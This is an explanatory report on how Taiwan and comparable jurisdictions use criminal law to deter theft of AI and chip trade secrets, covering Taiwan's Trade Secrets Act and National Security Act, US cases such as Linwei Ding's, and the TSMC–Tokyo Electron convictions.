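# Legal deterrence of economic espionage against AI research: Taiwan, comparable jurisdictions, and the comparison with technical security

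## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and how punishment is meant to prevent it

Economic espionage is the theft of trade secrets for the benefit of a foreign state or a body tied to it. A thief who targets a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may want a finished model, the code and documents behind it, or the know-how to build the next one. Governments try to deter such theft mainly by punishing it. They make the theft of trade secrets a crime, threaten longer sentences when a foreign state stands to gain, and give companies the right to sue. Some also impose sanctions. Developers use technical defences, such as access limits, isolated networks and monitoring, to make theft harder to commit or easier to detect.

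Taiwan, the United States, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have their own versions of these laws. Prosecutors have already used the American version against an engineer who took AI secrets from Google. Taiwan's leading cases concern chip manufacturing know-how, so it remains unclear how its law would apply to a trained model.

### What a thief can take

The most obvious target is the model itself, especially its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The American research organisation RAND explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that weights are valuable because they embody all the computing power, data and research that went into training. That training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing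 power and the model's architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which gives a company a fair chance of noticing or blocking their transfer. Few employees need to read the whole file. Most only need to query the model, which a developer can allow through an interface that does not permit copying. An outsider therefore has to break into the servers. An insider (a person with authorised access, such as an employee, a contractor or a supplier's engineer) has to get around the access limits or find a stray copy.

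In 2024, RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. A leak is not necessarily a theft, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That finding would not cover thefts that nobody noticed or that a company kept quiet.

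A rival can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining the file, by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Google Cloud reports that such attempts are increasing, for now mostly against the leading AI laboratories, and advises companies that sell access to their models to watch for suspicious query patterns.

Code and documents are smaller than weights and are kept in many more places. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, points out that researchers keep code on their own machines and that design notes accumulate in shared documents, email attachments, chat logs and drafts of conference talks. Stealing these files can be as simple as uploading them. The indictment of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, alleged that he had put hundreds of files into a personal account, according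 to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). The thousands of pages he took described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. Prosecutors said he began about three years after joining the company, while a young Chinese technology firm was trying to recruit him. A jury found him guilty in January 2026, but a judge later threw out half of the counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

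Algorithmic insights, the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better, are the hardest to guard. Examples include a new training method or a more efficient way to run a finished model. They matter because they can substitute for hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that, thanks to better algorithms, the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but others, such as the attention mechanism used in most of today's language models, fit into a few sentences. Experts at a workshop the RAND team held in 2025 said that an idea like attention could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

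A thief can therefore steal insights without touching a computer. Reading a screen over someone's shoulder can be enough. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, testers who tried this captured sensitive information in 91 per cent of attempts, and 49 per cent of attempts took less than 15 minutes. A stranger at a conference can steer a friendly conversation towards details a researcher should keep secret. Engineers who change jobs take what they know with them, sometimes without realising that any of it belongs to their old employer.

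A recent case at OpenAI concerns the alleged recording of private conversations. On 30 September 2026 the company found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, and a second allegedly turned up five days later in an unattended bag. In *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced the arrest of an employee on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials describe an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. OpenAI says that it lost no weights, source code or customer data, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, and no public information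 shows what the device recorded. The employee is presumed innocent. The charge carries a maximum sentence of five years, and prosecutors do not have to prove that anything said in the room was a trade secret.

The value of weights and insights also depends on who steals them. Stolen weights are immediately useful to anyone who can pay to run them. An insight is of little use to a buyer without chips, data and engineers, but a buyer who has those can apply it to one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and makes it far more usable. A rival who had learned of it before publication could have used it to improve every model it went on to train. The advantage from an insight lasts until others find the same idea, which may take a few weeks or years.

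### What counts as a trade secret

This material is a trade secret only if it is not generally known, it has value for that reason, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Its value or a company's wish to keep it is not enough on its own. These three requirements are much the same in most countries because they appear in Article 39(2) of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which the legal reference site IPPT summarises in *3.4 - Trade Secrets*.

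A trade secret must not be generally known or readily accessible among people who normally deal with that kind of information, but several firms can share one, as the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its value must come from its secrecy. Under the US Code (2021), that value may be actual or potential, so a training method that no product yet uses can qualify.

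A company has to take the secrecy measures itself, and confidentiality agreements are the standard example. According to WIPO, how much is enough depends on the value of the information, the risk that someone will take it and the cost of protecting it. A developer with a very valuable method therefore has to do more than a company with a less valuable secret. If it leaves the method in a folder open to all staff, a court may find that it has no trade secret. Technical defences make theft harder and also help to establish that the stolen information was a trade secret.

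Weights that a developer keeps on guarded servers easily fit the definition of a trade secret. Know-how in people's heads is harder to classify. The American definition covers methods and techniques "whether tangible or intangible". Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, information that an employee has memorised can be a trade secret if it meets the three tests. The instruction treats an employee's personal skills separately. An employer may therefore own a training recipe that an engineer has memorised, but it does not own the engineer's talent for devising recipes. Courts may struggle to tell the two apart in a field where people often change jobs.

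### Ordinary theft and economic espionage

US federal law has two crimes that cover stealing trade secrets. Ordinary trade-secret theft, under section 1832 of the federal criminal code, covers a thief who takes a secret for his own benefit or a competitor's. Economic espionage, under section 1831, also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body tied to it. The US Department of Justice gives the maximum prison sentence as 10 years per count of trade-secret theft and 15 years per count of economic espionage. The maximum fines per count are $250,000 and $5 million, respectively.

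Sending stolen trade secrets abroad does not by itself make the theft economic espionage. A jury convicted Ding on seven counts of each crime, but in August 2026 the judge found too little evidence that he meant or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and only the theft counts survived, Reuters reported. In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three engineers over data taken from Google and other companies, and some of the data had allegedly gone to Iran, according to *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, from the US Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The trade-secret charges in the *Indictment* (2026) fall under section 1832, which covers ordinary trade-secret theft. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors have since alleged that the engineer was in contact with the Saudi royal family, as CBS News reported in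 *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026), but contact alone would not prove economic espionage. Other countries use different criteria. Taiwan, for example, reserves its heaviest penalties for secrets in an official list of national core key technologies.

### Deterrence and a thief's arithmetic

Deterrence means preventing an act by making people expect to be caught and punished for it. A criminal statute therefore stops only thieves who consider prison beforehand, and once a theft has succeeded, a conviction cannot take the knowledge back from whoever received it. Technical defences aim to make the attempt fail, whether or not the thief fears prison. RAND grades these defences on five security levels according to the attacker they can withstand.

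A simple rule captures what punishment is supposed to do. A thief who weighs the odds will try if

s × G > p × L

where s is the chance that the theft succeeds, G the gain if it does, p the chance of being caught and convicted, and L the loss from punishment.

In an invented example, an engineer could sell a training method for $2 million (G) and has an 80 per cent chance of getting it out (s = 0.8). Conviction would mean a loss equivalent to $4 million (L), counting the fine, the lost career and the years in prison. The expected gain is 0.8 × $2 million, or $1.6 million. The expected loss is p × $4 million, where p is the chance of conviction, and it exceeds $1.6 million only if p is above 0.4. If the engineer puts p at 30 per cent, the theft looks worthwhile and the threat of punishment does not deter it.

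In general, the threat deters only if p is greater than s × G / L. Lawmakers could lower the threshold in the example to 0.2 by doubling the loss to $8 million, and a security team could do the same by halving the thief's chance of success. If a buyer instead offered more than $5 million, the expected gain would exceed the $4 million loss, and even certain conviction would not deter the thief.

A p of 0.4 is also harder to reach than it sounds. Someone has to notice the theft, trace it to a person, arrest that person and prove the case. If each step succeeds four times in five, the chance that all four succeed is about 0.41. A suspect may also flee after being identified. Constantin reported that prosecutors in the OpenAI case asked the court to keep the charge sealed because the engineer had the means to flee and would have an incentive to do so if he learned of it. He had a one-way ticket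 to Saudi Arabia for a flight three days after his arrest.

The rule assumes that thieves know the true value of p, but few do. They act on their own estimate, so an engineer who believes that nobody reads the upload logs will act as if p were zero, however good the monitoring is. The rule also leaves out motives other than money. Many employees are too loyal to steal from their colleagues even if they were sure to get away with it, while others steal for a cause or out of revenge, and their gain can't be measured in money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba and was recruited because of her political views.

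Heavier penalties can even make employees easier to coerce. A foreign service may persuade an employee to commit a small breach that seems harmless, then reveal that it was a serious offence and threaten to report it unless the employee keeps cooperating. Penalties also can't deter a researcher who gives away a method in conversation without realising that the other person is collecting it, because the researcher never decides to disclose it to a spy.

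Some thieves are beyond the law's reach. RAND lists "legal cover" among the resources of the most capable state groups, along with large budgets and the ability to intercept communications. For an intelligence officer who works from their own country, under a government that will not extradite its own people, p is close to zero, so a longer sentence hardly changes p × L.

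## Taiwan's offences and penalties

Taiwan punishes trade secret theft under two laws. The Trade Secrets Act covers all trade secrets and carries a heavier penalty when the thief intends to use them outside Taiwan. The National Security Act adds two harsher offences, but only for secrets about national core key technologies, which are set out in a government list. The sentence for stealing an AI model could therefore range from a short detention to 12 years in prison, depending on where the thief meant to use the model, whom the thief was working for and whether the list covers the stolen technology.

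The penalties in the table come from the Ministry of Economic Affairs' official English text of the *Trade Secrets Act* (2020) and the official Chinese text of the National Security Act (*國家安全法*, 2022) in the Ministry of Justice's law database (全國法規資料庫). A court may add the fine to the prison sentence. Attempts at any of the four offences are also punishable.

| Offence | Prison term | Possible fine | Fine if the gain exceeds the usual maximum |
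|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a trade secret (Trade Secrets Act, Article 13-1) | Up to 5 years, or a short detention | NT$1 million to NT$10 million | Up to 3 times the gain |
| Theft of a trade secret for use outside Taiwan (Trade Secrets Act, Article 13-2) | 1 to 10 years | NT$3 million to NT$50 million | 2 to 10 times the gain |
| Theft of a core-technology secret for use outside Taiwan (National Security Act, Articles 3 and 8) | 3 to 10 years | NT$5 million to NT$50 million | 2 to 10 times the gain |
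| Theft of a core-technology secret for a foreign power (National Security Act, Articles 3 and 8) | 5 to 12 years | NT$5 million to NT$100 million | 2 to 10 times the gain |

### The Trade Secrets Act

Taiwan defines a trade secret by the same three tests as most countries: secrecy, value that comes from the secrecy, and reasonable measures to protect it. The information can be a method, a program, a design or anything else useful in production, sales or operations. Model weights and unpublished training methods fit that wording. A secret that an employee develops as part of the job belongs to the employer unless their contract says otherwise.

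The legislature added the criminal articles in 2013. It last amended the act in December 2019, according to the amendment history in TIPO's *營業秘密法*, a copy of the act from August 2026 (TIPO is Taiwan's Intellectual Property Office). Article 13-1 covers four kinds of conduct:

- obtaining a secret by theft, embezzlement, fraud, threats, unauthorised copying or other wrongful means, or using or disclosing a secret obtained in that way
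- copying, using or disclosing, without permission, a secret that the person already knows or holds
- failing to delete or destroy a secret when its holder demands it, or hiding it
- acquiring, using or disclosing a secret while knowing that someone else obtained or handled it in one of these ways.

The prosecutor must also prove that the accused acted for illicit gain, whether their own or someone else's, or to cause the holder of the secret a loss. An engineer who copies a file by mistake has no such purpose. An engineer who downloads a model's weights in order to sell them has committed the offence before finding a buyer, because unauthorised copying is enough. If the security team cuts off the download halfway, the engineer can still be charged with attempted theft.

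Prosecutors can bring a case for this basic offence only if someone files a complaint. An AI developer can therefore keep a leak out of court, perhaps to avoid alarming its investors. Foreign companies can also file complaints, even if Taiwan has not formally recognised them as legal persons.

Prosecutors don't need a complaint if the thief intended to use the secret in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or a foreign country. They must prove this intention as well as the basic offence, and the minimum sentence is then one year. The recipient need not be a government or the country hostile to Taiwan, so an engineer who takes a training method to a start-up in California commits the same crime as one who takes it to a state laboratory in Beijing.

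For all four offences, the fine can increase with the thief's profit. When a penalty is fixed, a buyer can always offer enough to make the theft worthwhile. When the fine is k times the gain G, the thief compares an expected gain of s × G with an expected fine of p × k × G, where s is the chance of success and p is the chance of conviction. G cancels out, so the fine alone deters the theft if p is greater than s / k. If the chance of success is 80 per cent and the fine is ten times the gain, any chance of conviction above 8 per cent is enough, however much the buyer offers. This assumes that the court imposes the full multiple and that the thief can pay. Few engineers could pay ten times the price of a valuable secret, so the rule probably does more to deter companies.

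### The National Security Act

The legislature passed the offences for core technologies in May 2022, after chip companies had complained for years that Chinese competitors were poaching their engineers and stealing their secrets. The maximum fine is NT$100 million, which the Liberty Times put at US$3.37 million. The newspaper quoted the legislator Chao Tien-lin, who supported the bill and wanted Taiwan to become a model member of a "clean supply chain".

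The offences took effect only in December 2023, after the government published its first list of technologies (Taipei Times, 2023). Someone who stole a chip-making secret in early 2023 and did nothing further with it would therefore fall under the Trade Secrets Act alone.

The National Security Act covers the same four kinds of conduct as the Trade Secrets Act. For the gravest offence, the thief must act for a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile foreign force, for an organisation that one of these has set up or controls in substance, or for a person it has sent. This offence is Taiwan's nearest equivalent to the American crime of economic espionage. The text does not repeat the requirement that the thief act for the purpose of gain or harm, but the prosecutor must prove that the thief acted for one of the listed parties.

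That connection can be hard to prove, especially when the buyer is a private company with unclear ownership. The act therefore has a separate offence for taking a core-technology secret with the intent to use it outside Taiwan. It carries three to ten years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the recipient has ties to a government. An American prosecutor who cannot show an intended benefit to a foreign government has to rely on ordinary trade-secret theft, as happened in Linwei Ding's case. A Taiwanese prosecutor in the same position can still use a national security offence if the technology is on the list.

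Attempts are punishable because the consequences of the crime may be extremely serious, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026), a legal guide for investors. Under the act, a court may reduce or waive the punishment of offenders who turn themselves in, and it must waive it if their information leads to other offenders or prevents serious harm to national security. Offenders who confess during the investigation and throughout the trial may also receive a lighter sentence. These rules give engineers a way out if a foreign intelligence service is blackmailing them over an earlier, smaller breach, provided that they know about the rules and trust the court to apply them.

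If a public employee, including a teacher at a public institution, receives a final prison sentence for a core-technology offence, the state also stops their pension and claims back what it has already paid. For a professor close to retirement, this loss could exceed the fine.

### Company liability and the court

If a company's representative, agent or employee commits one of these crimes in the course of business, the court punishes the individual and also fines the company, within the range for that offence. The company at risk is usually the one that receives the secret. For example, an AI start-up can face a criminal fine if it hires an engineer who brings a former employer's code and builds it into the start-up's product. An employer is not liable if an employee steals for private profit, outside the job.

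The company has a defence if its representative did everything possible to prevent the crime. The English text of the Trade Secrets Act uses the word "utmost" for this standard, which is stricter than the "reasonable measures" the owner of a secret must take to protect it. Neither act lists the steps that would be enough. An unenforced clause in the staff handbook would be weak evidence, and a company would presumably have to show that it asked new recruits about material from earlier jobs, checked for unexplained files and acted on warnings.

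Cases involving the National Security Act's core-technology offences start in the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, a specialised court. Connected cases that would otherwise begin in the High Court go there too.

Prosecution can expose a trade secret further, since investigators, lawyers and experts may all have to read the stolen material. Prosecutors can order anyone with access to the investigation to keep its contents confidential. Breaking the order carries up to three years in prison in a Trade Secrets Act case and up to five years in a core-technology case. This protection may matter more than the length of the thief's sentence to an AI company deciding whether to report the theft of an unpublished training method.

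### The technology list

Under the National Security Act, a technology can go on the list only if its loss to a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile foreign force would seriously damage national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development. It must also either need state control because of international agreements, national defence or the protection of critical infrastructure, or be able to give Taiwan a leading technology or greatly strengthen an important industry.

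A board at the National Science and Technology Council, Taiwan's science ministry, reviews proposals for the list. Under the regulation on choosing core technologies (*國家核心關鍵技術認定辦法*), the board has 21 to 27 members, including academics, industry experts, and officials from defence, intelligence and the police. The Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, then publishes the list and sends a copy to the legislature for the record, so adding a technology does not require a new law.

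The first list, published on 5 December 2023, had 22 items. It included advanced chip packaging and the 14-nanometre chipmaking process, according to the Taipei Times (2023), as well as items in defence, space, agriculture and cybersecurity. On 1 November 2024 the council said it would add ten more, including AI chip design, the Taipei Times (2024) reported. The new list of 32 items took effect on 31 December 2024, according to the law firm Lee and Li in *Executive Yuan Publishes Amendment to the List of National Core Key Technologies*.

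In November 2025 the government extended the list to 42 items to better protect trade secrets, according to Chuang and Chan's *Taiwan expands list of core national technologies to strengthen trade secret protection*. On 11 November 2026 the council published a draft with 46. According to *黃仁勳情迷女間諜？* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, the draft adds four items and changes six, in fields that include semiconductors, AI, space, drones and biotechnology. Judging by the headline of *國科會擴大核心技術列管至46項 高階AI載板、無人機飛控入列*, from 台灣大紀元, the Taiwanese edition of the Epoch Times, the new items include high-end AI substrates, the layered boards that connect an AI chip to the rest of a computer. The council expected to finish its review and publish the final list by the end of 2026. No news of its adoption had appeared by early December, so the 42 items still seem to be in force.

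These reports name two AI items, chip design in 2024 and substrates in the 2026 draft, and both are hardware. None of the reports mentions model weights, training methods or AI software. On this evidence, the harshest penalties protect the chips that run AI models but probably not the models themselves. The main uncertainty is the ten items added in 2025, one of which may extend beyond hardware. A prosecutor might also argue that a broader item, such as one on cybersecurity, covers a particular AI program, and the outcome would depend on the item's official wording.

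Court practice so far gives little guidance on AI research. Chang, a Taiwanese patent lawyer, writes in *Taiwan’s recent developments in trade secret protection* that the criminal cases that have drawn public attention involve semiconductor secrets. The best-known convictions, in the case of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, also concern chip manufacturing.

The act does not exclude AI models. A model that gave Taiwan a lead in an important industry could meet the second of the two conditions if its loss would also do serious damage. The cabinet could then list, for example, "training methods for large AI models", and thefts committed after the listing would carry the higher penalties.

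A listed technology has this protection only if the stolen information is also a trade secret. Before the offences took effect, the prosecutor Liu Yi-chun argued in the Taipei Times (2023) that this double requirement makes convictions much harder. Liu preferred South Korea's approach, under which unauthorised access to or transfer of a protected technology is a crime in itself, with a heavier penalty for theft. The Taiwanese rule does benefit researchers, who cannot commit the offence by discussing published work with a foreign colleague, even if the subject is on the list, because published work is not secret.

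### Permission to travel to China

On the day it passed the new offences, the legislature also restricted travel to mainland China by people who work on certain state-funded research into core technologies. The restriction covers know-how that people carry in their heads.

A project is covered if its expected or actual results are on the technology list and more than half of its funding comes from government bodies. The regulation on identifying such projects (*政府機關(構)委託補助出資國家核心關鍵技術計畫認定辦法*) sets these thresholds. The funding body convenes at least five experts and officials to examine the project. If they decide it involves a core technology, the institution carrying it out must name the lead researcher and everyone whose work gives them access to technical secrets. The funding body then informs those people and sends their names to the National Immigration Agency. Whenever the cabinet adds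 or changes an item on the list, funding bodies have three months to review their projects again, including any that ended within the previous three years.

People on the register need approval before they enter mainland China. The duty also applies to those who did such research within the past three years, according to the lawyers Mao, Yu and Tien (2026) in *Investing In... 2026*. The fine for travelling without approval is NT$2 million to NT$10 million, according to a registration form from the immigration agency (移民署, *涉及國家核心關鍵技術業務人員（含離職或受委託、補助、出資終止人員）建檔名冊*). The maximum equals the highest ordinary fine for basic trade-secret theft, and it can apply even if the traveller disclosed nothing.

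Applicants submit an itinerary, any invitation and other evidence at least seven working days before leaving for China, according to *從事涉及國家核心關鍵技術人員赴陸納管及造冊通知作業*, an outline of the procedure. A panel decides each application, with members from the interior ministry, the National Security Bureau, the justice ministry and the Mainland Affairs Council, which handles relations with China. Current staff may travel for reasons such as visiting a spouse or close relative registered as living in China, seeing a sick relative or attending a work-related exchange. Changing planes in China also requires approval. In an emergency, the competent authority can agree to shorter notice. The interior ministry revised parts of its travel rules from 1 January 2026, according to the education ministry's notice to universities (教育部, 2026).

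Border officers can check a name against a register far more easily than a company can notice that an engineer has memorised a training method. But a researcher can still pass on the method by video call or at a conference in a third country. The rule also does not cover privately funded AI laboratories, and it covers public ones only if their research results are on the list.

Some public research falls under a separate scheme for "national core technology research projects", which Academia Sinica, the national academy, describes in a guide for its staff (中央研究院, 2025). The funding agency states in the contract that the project has this status, and the institution must then control the participants, the results and the data. This status is different from being on the list of core technologies, despite the similar name.

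### An invented theft of model weights

Suppose an engineer at a private laboratory in Taipei copies the weights of an unreleased language model onto a portable drive. The weights should count as a trade secret because the laboratory limits access to them and has made its staff sign confidentiality agreements. No item on the technology list covers the weights.

If the engineer plans to use the model at another company in Taiwan, the charge is basic trade-secret theft, which carries up to five years in prison and can be prosecuted only if the laboratory files a complaint. If the engineer then uses the weights in the new job, the court can also fine the new employer, unless its representative did everything possible to prevent the crime. If the engineer plans to take the model to a private company in Singapore, the charge is theft for use outside Taiwan, which carries one to ten years in prison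 and does not require a complaint.

If the engineer instead copied the weights for an institute that the Chinese government controls, the range would still be one to ten years, because the Trade Secrets Act does not distinguish between foreign recipients. If an item on the list covered the weights, the range would be five to 12 years for copying them for the Chinese institute and three to ten for copying them for the company in Singapore. Listing AI models would therefore raise the maximum sentence for helping a foreign state by only two years, but the minimum by four.

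But if the drive also held secret designs for an AI chip that fell within the 2024 item, the engineer could face a national security charge over those designs, even if the weights were worth far more to the institute.

If the laboratory had left the weights unprotected, they might not count as a trade secret. Charges under all four offences would then fail, because the National Security Act uses the Trade Secrets Act's definition of a trade secret. Prosecutors could still use Article 317 of the Penal Code, which punishes people who disclose commercial secrets in breach of a legal or contractual duty. According to Chambers, its requirements for secrecy measures are less strict. But it covers disclosure, so it would be of little use against an engineer whom the police caught with the drive before he had passed the weights to anyone.

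## How Taiwan's cases were detected, tried and punished

On 27 April 2026, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court issued the first convictions under Taiwan's core-technology offences. It sent four engineers to prison for passing on secrets of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, and fined the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, the Japanese equipment maker that received them. The secrets concerned chip manufacturing, but they were in technical documents that staff could open on a laptop, as is much of AI developers' know-how.

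### How the engineers took the secrets

Chen Li-ming worked at TSMC as a yield engineer, trying to raise the share of chips that work, before he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan. The company supplied TSMC with etching machines, which cut circuit patterns into silicon, and wanted to sell more of them for TSMC's advanced 2-nanometre process. Chen repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential data that would help Tokyo Electron improve its machines, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency.

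Chen usually photographed the documents on a colleague's screen. In August 2023 he met the engineer Wu Ping-chun in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters, where Wu opened a file on his work laptop and let him photograph it, according to Domino Theory's report on the court's summary of the facts. In May 2025 another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, opened a file remotely from home so that Chen could photograph it. A bar in Hsinchu and a TSMC plant in Tainan also appear in the judgment, according to Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan Cracks Down on TSMC Tech Leak*.

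A third TSMC employee, Chen Wei-chieh, used an unsuspecting colleague's password to enter the company's database, starting in May 2024. He sent Chen Li-ming pictures of files on the 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) process, the generation after 2 nanometres. An early report by Focus Taiwan (2026) described these as 14-nanometre secrets, which would be far older technology, but the court referred to 14 angstroms.

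The engineers' secrets fell under item 19 of the technology list, which covers manufacturing processes below 14 nanometres and the related gases, chemicals and equipment. Prosecutors charged them with taking a core-technology secret for use outside Taiwan, so the Taiwanese offence closest to economic espionage remained untested. The August 2023 session predated the core-technology offences, which came into force that December. This may be one reason prosecutors also brought charges under the Trade Secrets Act.

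Chen worked in Taiwan for a Taiwanese subsidiary, so his intention to use the secrets abroad was not obvious. The prosecutor Liu Yi-chun had warned in a 2022 study of the new offences that cases involving a foreign power's agents inside Taiwan could be difficult. The court convicted him, and according to Domino Theory, Tokyo Electron's foreign ownership was crucial to the result. Bruyas (2026), in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*, reports that TSMC told the court the secrets had gone no further than the subsidiary and its Japanese parent. This suggests that at least some of them left Taiwan.

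### How TSMC noticed

TSMC's internal monitoring detected what prosecutors called "abnormal access" to confidential files. The company has not publicly explained how the system works, but Chang Chung-hsin (2026), a legal scholar and former official at Taiwan's Intellectual Property Office (TIPO), collected press accounts of it in *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論*. According to these accounts, TSMC lets staff open a document only if they need it. It records who opens the document, when, from where and on what device, how long they spend on it and what they do. Software then looks for unusual patterns, such as mass downloads or an outside log-in by someone who is in the building.

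The system can flag someone who may be photographing a screen by how they turn the pages, though it cannot detect the phone itself. People reading for work skip about, while someone photographing a document tends to click through it at a regular pace. Newspapers reported that this regularity set off an alert when Chen Li-ming and a TSMC employee met at a Starbucks in Hsinchu, and that the café's cameras showed him photographing the laptop page by page. They also reported that, while still at TSMC, Chen had taken more than 400 pictures in remote sessions of about three minutes each, just short enough to avoid an alarm. Most of these details come from reports published in August 2025, before the trial, and the press accounts of the judgment do not repeat them.

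The monitoring also produced evidence for the trial. 智慧財產及商業法院's *刑事裁定 114年度刑國營訴字第1號* (2026), an order extending the detention of two defendants, cites TSMC's account records and monitoring logs alongside confidentiality agreements, chat messages, email attachments and the photographs. This evidence mattered because the suspects had tried to hide what they had done. Chen Li-ming had deleted chats, and Chen Wei-chieh replaced his phone and work computer after he learned that the others were under investigation.

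The monitoring was less successful at stopping the theft. Almost two years passed between the first photographs and TSMC's complaint to prosecutors. The theft of the 14-angstrom files came to light only later, apparently without help from the monitoring. After the first indictment, prosecutors examined whether Tokyo Electron Taiwan had done enough to prevent the crime, and found more TSMC material in its cloud storage. Lu Yi-yin, a Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee, had deleted photographs that Chen had taken. When the files reappeared, for unknown reasons, she told her employer, which informed investigators. Chen Li-ming then helped them identify Chen Wei-chieh. Chen Wei-chieh had borrowed a colleague's password, which may explain why TSMC had not caught him earlier, since the log would have shown the colleague's name.

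### From complaint to final judgment

Once TSMC had filed its complaint, the case moved quickly.

| Date | Event | Time since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Chen Li-ming photographs a file in TSMC's meeting room | About 23 months before |
| 8 July 2025 | TSMC files a complaint | – |
| 25–28 July 2025 | Investigators carry out searches and detain three engineers | 17 to 20 days |
| 27 August 2025 | Prosecutors indict the three | 7 weeks |
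| 2 December 2025 | Prosecutors charge Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 5 months |
| 5 January 2026 | Prosecutors charge Chen Wei-chieh and Lu, and bring further charges against Chen Li-ming and the company | 6 months |
| 27 April 2026 | The court gives judgment | 9½ months |
| 30 July 2026 | The Supreme Court rejects two appeals | Almost 13 months |

Taiwan's limit on detention before judgment may be one reason for the speed. For an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years, a trial court can hold a defendant for three months and then extend the detention three times, by up to two months each time. The trial court's detention of Chen Li-ming began on 1 September 2025. In March 2026 the judges granted the third extension, which ran until the end of May. If the court had not ruled by then, it would have had to release Chen, who had already deleted evidence.

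The Supreme Court's ruling made the sentences of two former TSMC employees final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). Lu's appeal was still open at that point.

### Why the sentences differed

The court gave each of the engineers a shorter sentence than prosecutors had sought, but it fined the company slightly more than they had asked for.

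| Defendant | Prosecutors sought | Sentence in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming, formerly of TSMC, then at Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 14 years (first indictment) | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh, TSMC | 1 to 8 years (range for the people charged in January) | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun, TSMC | 9 years | 3 years |
| Ko Yi-ping, TSMC | 7 years | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin, Tokyo Electron Taiwan | 1 to 8 years (same range) | 10 months, suspended for three years |
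| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | NT$145 million (two requests together) | NT$150 million, suspended for three years |

The range for the January defendants comes from TaiwanPlus' *Prosecutors Bring New Charges in Ongoing TSMC Trade Secrets Theft Case*.

Chen Li-ming received the longest sentence because he had committed five separate offences. He had arranged four sessions of photographing files and had received the pictures from Chen Wei-chieh. The court found that he had put Taiwan's economic security and the competitiveness of its industry at risk. In mitigation, it considered that he had acted to advance his own career, that Tokyo Electron supplies TSMC rather than competing with it, that the secrets had not spread further, and that TSMC had asked for leniency. The court also reduced his sentence because he had helped identify Chen Wei-chieh.

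Wu and Ko confessed during the investigation and at trial, and TSMC forgave them in writing. The court also credited Ko with helping to clarify the facts. Leniency rules for offenders who confess allow Ko's two-year sentence, which is below the usual three-year minimum for the offence. Chen Wei-chieh admitted copying the files and sending them to Chen Li-ming, but denied violating the National Security Act. TSMC had not forgiven him, and the court regarded the 14-angstrom files as especially sensitive.

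A victim's attitude can therefore greatly affect the sentence, and can even decide whether there is a prosecution. Chang Chung-hsin says that another TSMC employee, surnamed Liao, also let Chen Li-ming photograph files. Prosecutors found no intention to use that material abroad, so they could charge Liao only if TSMC complained, and it did not. Chang suspects that TSMC was rewarding Liao for cooperating. Taiwanese companies have long asked for the power to make such bargains in all trade-secret cases, but the government has refused, citing the national interest.

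The court convicted Lu of destroying evidence. It suspended her sentence and ordered her to pay NT$1 million to the treasury and attend six sessions of legal education.

Tokyo Electron Taiwan was the first company convicted under the act's core-technology provisions. According to The Standard's *Taiwan charges Tokyo Electrons Taiwan unit in TSMC trade secrets case*, prosecutors argued that the company had a legal duty to supervise Chen. Its internal rules contained general warnings, but prosecutors found no evidence that it had taken specific steps to prevent a theft. The court agreed that the company's supervision had been inadequate.

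The court suspended the fine because the company had cooperated after the discovery, settled with TSMC and taken steps to prevent a repetition. In return, the company must pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury within a year, which together equal the fine. The total, about US$4.8 million, is modest for a subsidiary of Japan's largest maker of chip equipment. Tokyo Electron also replaced the subsidiary's chairman, president and vice-president, and that disruption may have hurt more than the payments.

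### The alleged attempt to take secrets to China

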